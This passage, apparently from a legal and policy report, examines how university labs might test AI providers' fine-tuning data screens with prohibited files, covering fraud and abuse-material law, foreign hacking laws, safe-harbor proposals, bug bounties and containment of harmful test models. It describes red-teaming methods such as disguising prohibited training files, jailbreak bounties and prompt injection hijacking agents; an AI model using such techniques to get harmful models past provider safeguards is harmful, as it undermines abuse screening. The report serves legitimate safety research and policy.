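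The U.S. Copyright Office sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions, together with the medical device petition, into ten classes. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* names only one of them, on repair, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption. If one of the classes covers AI research, its supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. A lab that had shelved a project on its lawyers' advice about Section 1201 could supply the example that was missing in 2024. If no class covers AI research, supporters will probably have to wait about three years for another chance.

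### Lying to get an account

Most of the legal arguments for testers depend on the lab being honest about its identity. But a lab may want to hide its identity so that the provider treats it like any other customer. Scheffler argued in 2025 that anti-fraud laws can apply to research that uses deception, such as giving a false identity or purpose when opening an account.

The main federal statute is the wire fraud law, which carries up to 20 years in prison. It covers schemes to obtain money or property through false statements sent over interstate communications, which would include nearly any online sign-up form. The false statement must also be material, meaning roughly that it could influence the other side's decision. A false company name would often be material to a provider that checks who its customers are.

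Paying the full price isn't a complete defence to fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor won public work in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. It did the painting, but the Supreme Court upheld the convictions because fraud of this kind doesn't require an intent to cause financial loss. A provider that was paid in full could still say that a customer had tricked it into the deal by lying.

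A lab would have a better argument about property. The contractor in *Kousisis* was after money, whereas the lab wants to know how a screen behaves. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that depriving someone of information they need to make a business decision is not, by itself, property fraud. But the lab does obtain computing time and a customised model, which a prosecutor could call property. Prosecution of a careful academic group seems unlikely, but the Justice Department's CFAA policy of not charging good-faith researchers doesn't cover wire fraud.

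A lab that registers under its real name without disclosing its test takes less legal risk than one that lies about its identity, but it still agrees to terms it plans to break. California law treats a promise made with no intention of keeping it as a form of deceit, so a provider could sue for fraud as well as breach of contract. To win on fraud, the provider would have to prove that it relied on the promise and suffered a loss as a result, but the court could then award punitive damages.

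An honest belief that the contract allows the test would weaken a claim of deceit, because the lab would not have made a promise it never meant to keep. The lab therefore has good reason to write down its reading of the terms before it opens the account. It should not use another real person's identity, because doing so to commit wire fraud can add a separate federal offence with a mandatory two-year sentence.

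*Sandvig* doesn't resolve any of this, because the court ruled only on the CFAA.

### Files that are illegal for any purpose

A strict-liability offence is one where the prosecution doesn't have to prove a guilty state of mind about some part of the offence. Testers sometimes use the term more loosely for material that is illegal to possess for any purpose, above all child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material is not a strict-liability offence in the full sense under US federal law, because a prosecutor must still show that the defendant *knowingly* possessed it. But once the lab knows what a file contains, a good reason for having it is no defence.

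The law has no general exception for research, but it does have a narrow defence for someone who possessed fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. That might protect a lab that accidentally found an image in a public dataset. In 2023 Stanford researchers found abuse images in LAION-5B, a large public collection of links to images that developers used to train image generators. A lab that deliberately assembled a test set could not use the defence, and uploading the files to a provider could be a further and more serious offence.

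A provider can waive its own contract claims, but it can't waive criminal law. Even if OpenAI or Google invited a lab to test the company's screening for child sexual abuse material, the lab would commit a crime by assembling real images. The provider would also have to report them, because US law requires online services to report apparent abuse material once they know about it.

US federal law on child sexual abuse material also covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, so using artificial images does not remove the legal risk. Training files for chatbots usually contain only text, which falls outside the main US possession statute, though obscenity law can apply to some of it. Canada's definition of child sexual abuse material expressly includes some written material, so a text file that is lawful to possess in the United States could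 be a crime to possess in Canada.

The lab therefore has to leave such files out of its 200, so its rejection rate does not measure how well the screen catches the most serious category. The Hacking Policy Council had listed getting a model to produce synthetic child abuse material among the flaws researchers should study, but a copyright exemption would not have made the output legal.

#### The British plan for authorised testers

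English law is a little more flexible about possessing indecent images of children, but not about making them. A person charged with possession can argue that they had a legitimate reason. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a case about a university lecturer, the court accepted that genuine research could qualify but advised scepticism towards anyone who claimed it. There is no such general defence for *making* an image, which includes downloading one and would include having a model generate one.

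In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce abuse material. The amendment would change the criminal law, which a company's promise cannot do, but it would protect only testers that the government approves. To test lawfully, an independent university lab would have to get approval or work with an approved tester, and would give up some independence either way.

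### Hacking laws outside the United States

A lab outside the US also has to follow its own country's hacking law, and some of these laws now address good-faith research more explicitly than the CFAA does.

Portugal has gone furthest of the three countries considered here. In December 2025 it amended its cybercrime law so that certain acts by security researchers are no longer punishable. The researchers' sole aim must be to find vulnerabilities they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They may not seek financial gain beyond their normal pay. They must limit their work to what is necessary, avoid disrupting services or damaging data, and promptly report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They must also keep any data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

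An open upload of 200 files fits some of these conditions well. The lab can run its jobs slowly and report the results to the provider before it publishes them. It is less clear whether a leaky content screen legally counts as a vulnerability, and the same doubt affects the US charging policy. The lab did not create the weakness in the screen, but it did create any harmful model the test produced, so it would be wise to delete the model as soon as it has its measurements. The exemption also rules out social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. A lab that used a false name to talk its way past a provider's identity check might lose protection for the whole study.

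The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no such exemption. It makes unauthorised access to a program or data an offence with a maximum sentence of two years, and it has no public-interest defence. Like an American lab, a British lab would have to argue that its account gave it authority to upload the files. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities under certain safeguards. He presented it as a protection for cybersecurity work, so even a broad version might not cover tests of a model's safety.

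Latvia has published a draft amendment to its National Cyber Security Law that would create a safe harbor for researchers. The defence ministry consulted the public on the draft until 28 August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the community site of the disclosure project disclose.io.

A national exemption protects a tester only from that country's own prosecutors. If a Portuguese university tests a service in California, the provider's terms still bind it, and the CFAA can apply to access from abroad. The provider can also close the university's account, and Portugal's amendment would not require the provider to restore it.

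## Proposals for a safe harbor

A provider could remove much of the legal risk of testing its fine-tuning service without any change in the law, because the provider holds most of the civil claims that a tester has to worry about. It could offer a legal safe harbor by promising not to sue good-faith researchers who follow set rules. It could also offer a technical safe harbor by promising not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or to restore them after a suspension. Software companies have offered legal safe harbors to security researchers for years. Technical safe harbors are newer, and would probably matter more to a lab that is ten files into a 200-file test.

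### From software security to AI

People who report security flaws sometimes face legal threats. In 2021, Missouri threatened to sue a reporter who had flagged a flaw in a state website, a case that Longpre and colleagues cite in their safe harbor paper. Companies that wanted to hear about flaws began to publish vulnerability disclosure policies, which set out what outsiders may test and how to report flaws, and many added a promise not to sue. GitHub promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over good-faith violations of its bug bounty policy, and gives researchers a limited exemption from its site rules. HackerOne (2022) then published a short standard text, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, for its customers to adopt.

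Social media researchers faced a similar problem in 2021, when Facebook disabled the accounts behind New York University's Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising. The following year Abdo and colleagues, writing for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, proposed a safe harbor for researchers and journalists who study the platforms. It would protect people based on how they did their research rather than who they were.

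Longpre and colleagues adapted these ideas to AI in March 2024. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a policy memo by three of the same researchers, reports that more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Longpre and colleagues argue that AI companies have even more control over outside research than social media companies do, because outsiders need an account to use the leading models and can't see what the models write for other people. Most AI companies that had a safe harbor at the time limited it to security problems, such as getting into another user's account, so a lab that found a fine-tuning service's data screen accepting files meant to train a hateful chatbot would probably have had no protection.

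### The clauses of the 2024 proposal

In the legal part, the company promises not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and complies with its vulnerability disclosure policy. It makes four specific commitments:

- It will not claim under Section 1201 that the researcher bypassed a technical measure.
- It considers the research authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws.
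- It waives any terms of service and usage policies that would prohibit the research, for that research only.
- If somebody else sues the researcher, it will take steps to make known that they acted in good faith.

The waiver would help the 200-file test most, because openly uploading prohibited files probably breaches the contract but probably isn't hacking. It could also help the lab get its research approved by the university. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) points out that some institutions review research plans before work starts, and that restrictive terms might otherwise hinder approval. The waiver would not obviously cancel the lab's indemnity, though, because a promise to cover the provider's costs doesn't restrict what the lab may do.

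The authorisation clause matters more for a lab that disguises its files, because it is unclear whether a content filter counts as a barrier to access. Companies sometimes allege hacking in disputes about AI research. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence.

The technical part is weaker. The company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It also agrees not to limit research on the grounds that the results may be against its interests, and to run an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals. If it restricts an account for alleged misuse, it offers a transparent appeal, and it reinstates researchers it has wrongly penalised. A company whose automated system suspended a lab for two weeks could plausibly claim to have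 kept all of these promises.

Both parts are meant to cover research into any flaw, including every kind of output that the usage policy forbids. For tests of fine-tuning, though, the technical safe harbor would need to leave the provider's screen on and remove only the penalties. The paper describes it as protecting accounts from moderation as well as suspension, which makes sense for a researcher who wants to see what a model will write. But if a provider switched off moderation for the lab's account, all 200 files would go through and the lab would learn nothing about the screen.

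#### What the researcher promises in return

Researchers may test only systems the company lists as in scope. They must not violate privacy, disrupt systems, destroy data or harm other users' experience. If a flaw exposes other people's data, researchers must stop, report it immediately and delete their copies.

Researchers must also report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A lab that reported its results on 1 March could publish the details from 30 May. This gives the provider time to fix the flaws and the lab a date after which the provider can't block publication.

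Reporting results immediately could distort the test. If the lab reports the first file that passes the provider's screen and the provider then changes the screen, the remaining files test a different screen. Since 200 small fine-tuning jobs take under a week, the rules could let the lab report everything at the end, except for a finding dangerous enough to need immediate action.

Because researchers must stay in scope, a company could adopt every clause and still leave testing of its fine-tuning service unprotected by omitting the service from the list of systems in scope.

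### Who qualifies as a researcher

One objection to a safe harbor is that attackers would claim to be researchers. According to a document on bug bounties published by the Senate Commerce Committee, criminals don't wait for a company to start a programme and gain nothing by joining one. Longpre and colleagues also note that researchers can claim the protection only if a later review finds that they followed the rules. Someone who trained a model for fraud and then used it could still be sued.

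These are good answers for the legal safe harbor, since legal protection is of little use to someone who ignores the law anyway. They are weaker for the technical safe harbor, because a slow suspension may give an attacker time to get what they want before anyone examines their conduct. The paper therefore suggests deciding who qualifies either before the test or after a suspension. It also acknowledges that the proposal needs a fuller discussion of counterarguments and more evidence on the trade-offs.

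#### Review before the test

Under the first method, providers would let trusted outside organisations, such as universities, government bodies or civil society groups, decide who gets access. Longpre and colleagues suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that already brings AI companies and nonprofits together to share resources. Each partner would get its own access keys, approve its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse under those keys. Meta has tried a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

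For the 200-file test, the lab would send its plan to a partner university, describing the categories of prohibited content, who would handle any harmful models and when it would delete them. If the university approved, the lab would upload its files under the university's key. After ten straight rejections, the provider would review the account, recognise the key and keep the account open. The lab could then finish the test. If the screen rejected all 200 files, the lab could put the acceptance rate at no more than 1.5 per cent, compared with 26 per cent if it had been stopped after ten.

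But a provider that recognises the lab's key will know the customer is a tester, and might check the lab's files more carefully than other customers', perhaps without meaning to. The partner could avoid this by giving the lab an ordinary key and keeping a private list, which the provider would consult only after its systems flagged an account.

Choosing the partners is another difficulty. The paper warns that companies might accept only a few, or exclude organisations that tend to criticise them. A partner that has to answer for misuse also has a reason to approve only low-risk studies. Researchers could then continue to avoid the most dangerous problems because somebody might object.

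#### Review after a suspension

The second method starts with registration instead of approval. Researchers file a form with their names, access key, institution, research aims, timeline and the sensitive topics that will break the usage policy. If the provider's systems flag an account, the provider looks for a matching form. If it finds none, it can suspend the account. If it finds one, it asks:

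1. Does the account belong to a recognised research institution?
2. Do the violations match the registered topics and timeline?
3. Is there any evidence that the researcher has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw without notice?

A provider that still has concerns after receiving satisfactory answers may suspend the account, but it has to explain why to the lab's supervisor or institution. The lab can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and the paper suggests 30 days as a fair limit.

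Suppose the provider flags the lab after its tenth rejected file. If the lab has registered and answers the provider's questions satisfactorily, it continues the test and loses nothing. If the provider suspends it anyway and the lab wins its appeal, it uploads the other 190 files a month later. The provider may have changed the screen by then, so the lab should treat the two batches as separate tests. This loses little precision, because if all 190 files are rejected, the lab can still put the acceptance rate at no more than 1.6 per cent.

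A lab can win an appeal too late to resume testing. If OpenAI had used a 30-day appeal process and suspended a lab on 7 December 2026, the lab might have won its appeal on 6 January 2027, the day OpenAI stops its remaining customers from creating fine-tuning jobs. A successful appeal would also have to protect the rest of the registered study. If every ten rejections led to another suspension and 30-day appeal, the lab would need 19 appeals, or about 19 months, to send 200 files.

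Registration makes researchers easier to recognise. In the earlier hypothetical example, 5 of the 1,000 accounts uploading prohibited files belonged to labs. If all five labs registered and one attacker also registered, five of the six registered accounts would belong to labs. To register, an attacker would need a recognised institution to confirm the project, which is harder to fake than an email address.

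Combining the two methods seems worthwhile for fine-tuning. A test can create a harmful model before the provider suspends the account, so an independent reviewer should check the containment plan before the test starts. The provider should then learn who the lab is only if it flags the account.

#### Who has the last word

A safe harbor gives researchers little protection if the company can decide afterwards that their work wasn't in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in their security policies. Longpre and colleagues call removing this kind of clause the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. Under such a clause, a lab that published a rejection rate embarrassing to the company would have to rely on that company's goodwill.

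To stop someone from training a dangerous model, a provider needs only the power to act before a committee decides. It could suspend an account within minutes and leave the final decision to an independent reviewer.

Under the paper's proposal, researchers may have to justify their conduct in court. Most disputes with OpenAI and Anthropic would go to arbitration instead, so rulings would do little to establish what good faith means. The companies would do better to write examples of good faith into the policy.

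### HackerOne's standard text

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that its customers can adopt. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes it as an attempt to give AI researchers protections similar to those in the Justice Department's charging policy.

In HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, an adopter makes promises close to the legal part of the 2024 proposal. It exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms, undertakes not to sue or report the researcher, and will make the researcher's good faith known if somebody else sues. The main differences from HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, the security version, are in the definitions and conditions:

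| | Security statement | AI statement |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Accessing a computer solely for testing, investigation or correction | Accessing or using an AI system for testing, evaluation, investigation or correction |
| What the researcher looks for | A security flaw or vulnerability | A potential flaw, vulnerability or unintended outcome |
| What the findings must mainly promote | Security or safety of that class of machines or services, or of their users | Security or safety of the AI system, or of its users |
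| Condition | A good-faith effort to follow the programme's guidelines | The researcher reports the work to the adopter |
| Conflicting terms | Waived | Exempted "on a limited basis" |

"Unintended outcome" is the most useful addition, because a researcher no longer has to show that a hateful or dangerous reply is a security problem. However, the AI statement's requirement about findings is narrower. A lab that compared four fine-tuning services might want to improve the whole industry, but it would have to argue that its work also mainly served each system it tested. Sending each provider its own results would help the lab make that argument.

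The AI statement also gives examples of conduct that may not count as good faith: withholding findings until somebody pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, taking sensitive data, and copying or training a system to create a competing product.

#### Does it cover harmful training data?

The wording probably covers an open upload of the 200 files. A lab that submits a file to see whether the screen stops it is using an AI system to test for a potential flaw, at least if the screen counts as part of the system. The example about training concerns only competing products, and a few test models that the lab deletes don't compete with anything. The adopter also promises not to sue over bypassing technological measures, which would help with disguised files.

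The harder requirement to meet is that researchers design their work to avoid any harm to individuals or the public. A lab that keeps its models private and deletes them has a good argument that it complies, but HackerOne doesn't mention harmful models. Researchers are supposed to contact the adopter before doing anything the policy doesn't address, so a careful lab would have to ask first. That would alert the adopter to the test, and the lab might wait weeks for a reply.

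Adopting the statement also doesn't widen a programme's scope, as HackerOne explains in its guidance to customers. If a provider lists its chatbot but not its fine-tuning service, the statement doesn't protect a lab that tests the fine-tuning service. The requirement to report is a smaller problem, because a lab whose test ends after ten rejections may think it has nothing to report. It should submit those results anyway to be sure of protection.

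HackerOne's AI statement makes no express promise about accounts. A company that adopts it and exempts the research from its usage policy would find it awkward to suspend the lab for breaking that policy, but could still use any right it has to end the contract without giving a reason. The statement is therefore a legal safe harbor, but it doesn't protect the lab from losing its account, the problem most likely to stop a 200-file test.

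HackerOne's guidance partly addresses the problem of "sole discretion". Under it, organisations shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and they can't withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. These principles are not in the short statement that researchers rely on, so it is unclear whether a researcher could hold an adopter to them.

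### Prosecutors and other people's claims

A company can waive only its own claims, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their legal safe harbor would protect researchers from civil liability but not from prosecution. They recommend that governments add protection for research on illegal content, either by statute or through a policy statement like the Justice Department's.

A provider's safe harbor promise would still have some effect in a criminal case, because both of the CFAA offences that could apply to a test depend on a lack of authorisation. That would be hard to prove if the provider had published a statement calling the research authorised. The promise would not protect researchers from charges over files that are illegal to possess, and the provider would have to report apparent child abuse material whatever it had promised.

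Other private parties, such as a person whose messages were in a training file, can also sue. Under both the 2024 proposal and HackerOne's text, the company would make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. That statement might help as evidence, but it wouldn't cover legal fees.

HackerOne's statement applies only to systems the adopter owns or controls, so a lab testing Claude on Amazon Bedrock would need promises from both Anthropic and Amazon. GitHub partly solves this problem in its own bug bounty. Before it shares details of a report with an affected company, it gets the company to commit not to take legal action against the researcher. A cloud provider could ask for the same commitment from every developer whose models it hosts.

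### Proposals for government action

Klyman and colleagues report that several companies had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until the government compelled them to, so their 2024 memo asks Congress to act. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill about access to social media data, contained a safe harbor for researchers. The memo proposes extending that safe harbor to generative AI platforms, including Microsoft Azure, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's API. It also asks Congress to require those companies to share data about their AI systems with researchers.

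Unlike a provider's promise, a statute could protect researchers from legal action by third parties and prosecutors, and the provider couldn't withdraw it after bad publicity.

The memo's other proposal would expand a bug bounty that Congress had told the Defense Department to develop for the foundational AI models it was integrating into its work. Under the draft wording, the bounty would cover unsafe behaviour as well as security vulnerabilities. It would apply only to models the department uses, so a university lab that wants to test an ordinary commercial service would gain little from it directly.

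In their 2025 brief, Klyman and colleagues argue that policymakers should mandate safe harbors if companies don't adopt them. They cite the EU's rules on social media research as a precedent. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because those rules mostly give researchers access to data that a platform already holds. A fine-tuning test puts new and possibly harmful material on the provider's machines, so legislators would have to decide how researchers should contain it.

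One of two 2026 bills on related problems is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced in June. The substitute text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), defines flaws to include safety problems and other undesirable effects as well as security problems, so a data screen that accepts prohibited files would easily count. The bill would set up voluntary reporting but gives no legal protection to the person who found the flaw.

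Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) followed on 21 July. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The agency would run a subsidised, secure test-bed where companies, federal bodies and "qualified independent expert participants" could examine such models. It could limit what researchers publish as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information.

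The bill's test-bed would help by giving some outside experts lawful access without an ordinary customer account. But developers would have to hand over only the model and the software needed to run it, which doesn't include the screen on uploaded training data, so the experts could probably fine-tune a model without learning whether the public service would have accepted their files. The bill's testing provisions also don't protect someone who tests the public service uninvited.

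Another proposal, *FRONTIER*, would shorten the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and require yearly reports on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Stronger auditing could improve screening, but a formally engaged auditor doesn't face the problem that an uninvited lab with 200 prohibited files does.

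### Containing the model that a test creates

Klyman and colleagues argue that more testing adds no safety risk, since foreign adversaries will look for the same flaws anyway. That claim is too strong for fine-tuning, because a test can produce a harmful model that didn't exist before, and fixing the service's screening afterwards doesn't remove that model. In ordinary security research, the bug already exists and the danger ends when the company fixes it.

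They also answer, more convincingly, that a safe harbor protects only research that follows strict rules. None of the clauses above deals specifically with a model left over from a test, so a safe harbor for fine-tuning would need some rules of its own.

The lab should write its own examples for the test files, with no real people's information and nothing that is illegal to possess. It should also avoid working instructions for serious harm, such as building a weapon. A file can clearly break a usage policy without containing information that would help anyone who stole it. Tests under these limits would provide less evidence about how the screen handles the most dangerous files, and the lab should state this when it publishes.

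The lab would run no more training than its tests require. To test the screen on uploaded data, it only needs to know whether the service accepts a file, not to have a finished model. A provider could offer a mode that runs the real data check and then stops. Without one, the lab could cancel each job as soon as training begins. It would complete training only for the files it needs to test the provider's check on finished models.

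Only named researchers should be able to query a finished test model, using a fixed set of prompts they registered beforehand, and they shouldn't connect it to other software. On most hosted services, the provider can enforce these limits because the model stays on its machines. Tinker lets customers download the weights, so the rules there should forbid downloading a harmful test model, since the provider couldn't check whether the lab had deleted every copy.

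**Deletion on a fixed date.** The model should be deleted, along with any versions saved during training. Deleting them immediately would make it hard for the provider to reproduce the flaw or for a reviewer to check the result. A reasonable rule might be to delete them once the provider has confirmed the finding, and no later than the end of the 90-day confidentiality period. The lab could keep its upload records and scores. It could also keep the training files until other researchers had checked the work, but it would need to store them securely, because anyone who has them could train a similar model elsewhere.

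A lab whose account is suspended can't delete the models stored there. The provider should block all use of the models during an appeal but keep them until the reviewer decides, since they may be the lab's evidence that it did the work it registered. The provider should then delete them and confirm the deletion in writing.

A safe harbor would also have to limit the number of harmful models a lab could train, which would make the lab's estimates less precise. If the data screen accepted a tenth of the 200 files, the lab could train 20 models. If the provider's second check then blocked all 20, the lab could conclude only that this check probably lets through no more than 14 per cent of such models. To lower that figure to 5.8 per cent, the lab would have to train 50 models, which would mean uploading about 500 prohibited files at the same acceptance rate. An independent reviewer would have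 to decide whether the extra precision justified training 30 more harmful models.

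## Bug bounties and flaw reporting

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft invite some outside testing through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws within a stated scope. Bounties often include a legal safe harbor, which can give researchers limited permission to test. A lab that wanted to test a fine-tuning service's screening with 200 prohibited files would need a bounty that covers that screening. None of the four companies seems to mention such screening in its public bounty rules, although OpenAI has paid for a report about fine-tuning at least once.

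### From scope to disclosure

A bounty's scope is the list of products and kinds of flaw that the company wants to hear about. The company also sets rules of engagement for the testing. Microsoft, for example, forbids researchers from overloading its services, tricking its staff or accessing other customers' data.

A researcher who finds a flaw sends the company a report with steps for reproducing it. The company's engineers then triage the report, meaning they try to reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is. According to Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, this typically takes two weeks. Microsoft then decides whether to pay and how much. It normally pays only the first person to report a flaw. A researcher who disagrees with a decision can ask for one review within 30 days.

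Microsoft's disclosure rules would be awkward for a university. Researchers must keep a submission confidential until Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and can't include it in a paper under review. For 30 days after the fix, they must still withhold details that would help attackers. Anyone who sets Microsoft a deadline for the fix forfeits the bounty. If a fix took a year, a lab would wait 13 months to publish in full, compared with about three months under the 2024 safe harbor proposal. Staff at public universities also need permission from an ethics officer, and Microsoft pays the award to the university instead of the researcher.

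A lab that deliberately gives up a bounty of a few thousand dollars to publish early could also lose its legal protection, because Microsoft's safe harbor covers only accidental or good-faith violations of the bounty terms.

Researchers who test outside a bounty's scope usually lose its legal protection as well as the payment. Microsoft, for example, waives its conflicting site policies only for research that is consistent with the bounty's terms. A researcher who tests something else has the same standing as any other customer and may have broken the terms of service. It can be hard to tell whether a company has excluded a flaw only from payment or also from its promise not to sue, so a lab should ask before assuming that the promise still applies.

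### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety and abuse problems, alongside its existing security bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The new programme accepts problems that pose a meaningful risk even if they aren't security vulnerabilities. A lab reporting that a fine-tuning service's data screen lets through data it should block would therefore not have to show that this is a security flaw, which is difficult to do under the Justice Department's charging policy.

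Most of the listed problems concern agents, AI products that take actions for a user. For example, OpenAI accepts reports that an attacker's text can hijack someone's agent and make it leak their data, if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of exposed proprietary information and of weaknesses in its account controls, such as ways to evade a suspension or ban. A banned lab shouldn't take this as permission to return and finish its 200 files, because showing OpenAI that a ban can be evaded is different from evading one to continue a study.

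OpenAI's public bug bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI gives mild examples, in which a model uses rude language or provides information that is easy to find with a search engine. For some more serious harms, OpenAI runs private campaigns that researchers apply to join. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which took applications for three weeks, offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety. The campaign covered one model and one kind of attack, so an accepted researcher would have had no obvious permission to upload training files.

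OpenAI's announcement of the safety bounty doesn't mention fine-tuning, but a lab could argue that the bounty's rules cover a failure to screen out harmful training data. OpenAI may reward unlisted flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. The rules also cover design flaws that let people bypass abuse protections and could cause material harm, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Screening training data protects against abuse, and rejecting a particular kind of file is a fairly specific fix. OpenAI could reply that the harm comes from what the fine-tuned model writes, so the report is really about a jailbreak.

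The lab would find out which view OpenAI takes only after uploading the files and reporting the result. A case-by-case clause is reasonable for deciding who gets paid, but it does little to reassure a university lawyer who has to approve the test beforehand. A researcher can earn at most $7,500, for a severe problem that they can reproduce consistently.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

#### Anthropic

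Anthropic limits its public bounty to its infrastructure and code. The version of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and other problems with what Anthropic's models write, and asks people to email those to a separate address. It doesn't mention fine-tuning. Anthropic would probably apply the exclusion to a flaw in the screening of fine-tuning data, even if a lab argued that the screen is code, because the reported problem would be that customers can build a model that produces harmful content. Customers also fine-tune Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and a bounty for Anthropic's own systems can't authorise tests of Amazon's.

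Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks through narrower programmes. In 2024 it offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for new attacks that worked across many topics in high-risk areas, such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later round that raised the limit to $25,000 and tested safeguards the company had not yet released.

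In 2026 Anthropic also began accepting reports on HackerOne about jailbreaks that unlock dangerous cybersecurity help from its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model, so a training file does not seem to count.

With that programme, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates how serious such a jailbreak is from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new scores 0 regardless of the other factors.

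This is a sensible way to rank jailbreaks, but it could undervalue failures of fine-tuning screens. The only Claude model that Amazon listed for fine-tuning in mid-2026 dates from March 2024. A harmful version of it would probably give an attacker little that they couldn't get from a newer open-weight model, so a screening failure might rate 0. The same weakness would matter much more if Amazon later used the screen for a stronger model.

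#### Google

Google started a bug bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It pays up to $30,000 for flaws such as leaks of sensitive data, model theft, and "rogue actions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Jailbreaks and alignment problems are out of scope.

Google wants people to report worrying content through the feedback tools inside its products. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that these tools record details such as the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem. The tools suit a user who has just received one bad reply, but they are awkward for reporting a rejection rate for 200 files.

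Google sells fine-tuning through its cloud business, which has a separate bug bounty. A 2025 copy of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covers nearly any cloud product that handles reasonably sensitive user data. A flaw that exposed one customer's training files to another would likely qualify. Google would be more likely to treat a failure to screen out prohibited training files as a content problem, because it exposes nobody's data.

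#### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $100 and $30,000 for flaws in the company's consumer chatbot, and doesn't list Azure's fine-tuning service. Microsoft excludes content-related problems from the program and tells researchers to send flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. The second rule could confuse researchers on Azure, where the model may be OpenAI's but Microsoft runs the safety checks, so a report about those checks should go to Microsoft.

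Until September 2025, Microsoft's Copilot bounty listed awards for "model manipulation", which included tampering with the data used to train or fine-tune a model. In a 2024 version of its severity ratings, Microsoft rated such tampering critical if the model served other people but low if only the attacker saw the output, so a finding from a lab's private test model would have been rated low.

Microsoft also pays up to $5,000 for serious flaws in cloud services that its specialised bounties don't cover. To qualify, a flaw must let an attacker gain extra privileges, obtain information, run code remotely or impersonate something, and a weak data screen allows none of these.

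Microsoft's rules of engagement, which apply to all its online services, are more encouraging than its bounties. In them, Microsoft invites researchers to test AI models by trying to bypass their restrictions, as long as they stay within their own account. A lab could fairly describe its 200 uploads as this kind of testing. But under the same rules, customers remain subject to the terms of the service, and Microsoft may suspend them or take legal action over a breach. The invitation would help the lab show good faith, but it doesn't clearly override Azure's ban on the files.

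| Company | Is a failure of fine-tuning screening in scope? | Where a lab could report one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unmentioned, but might qualify case by case | The safety bounty |
| Anthropic | Unmentioned, and probably excluded as a problem of model content | The model safety email address |
| Google | Unmentioned, and probably excluded as a content problem | In-product feedback |
| Microsoft | Azure fine-tuning is not listed, and content problems are excluded | The researcher portal, as "AI derived harm" |

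### One example or a rate

Even a bounty that covered fine-tuning would be a poor fit for the 200-file test, because bounties reward people for finding a flaw and the lab wants to know how common it is. Anthropic asks researchers not to exploit a flaw beyond the minimum needed to prove that it exists. Microsoft requires them to report it immediately and forbids any use of it beyond the first proof. For most software, one demonstration is enough to prove a flaw, and more would only add risk.

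A screen that makes occasional mistakes is different. Suppose it rejects the lab's first nine files and accepts the tenth, and the lab has to stop there. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the acceptance rate *p* has these ends:

- At the upper end, nine rejections in a row would have only a 2.5 per cent chance, so (1 − *p*)^9 = 0.025 and *p* is about 34 per cent.
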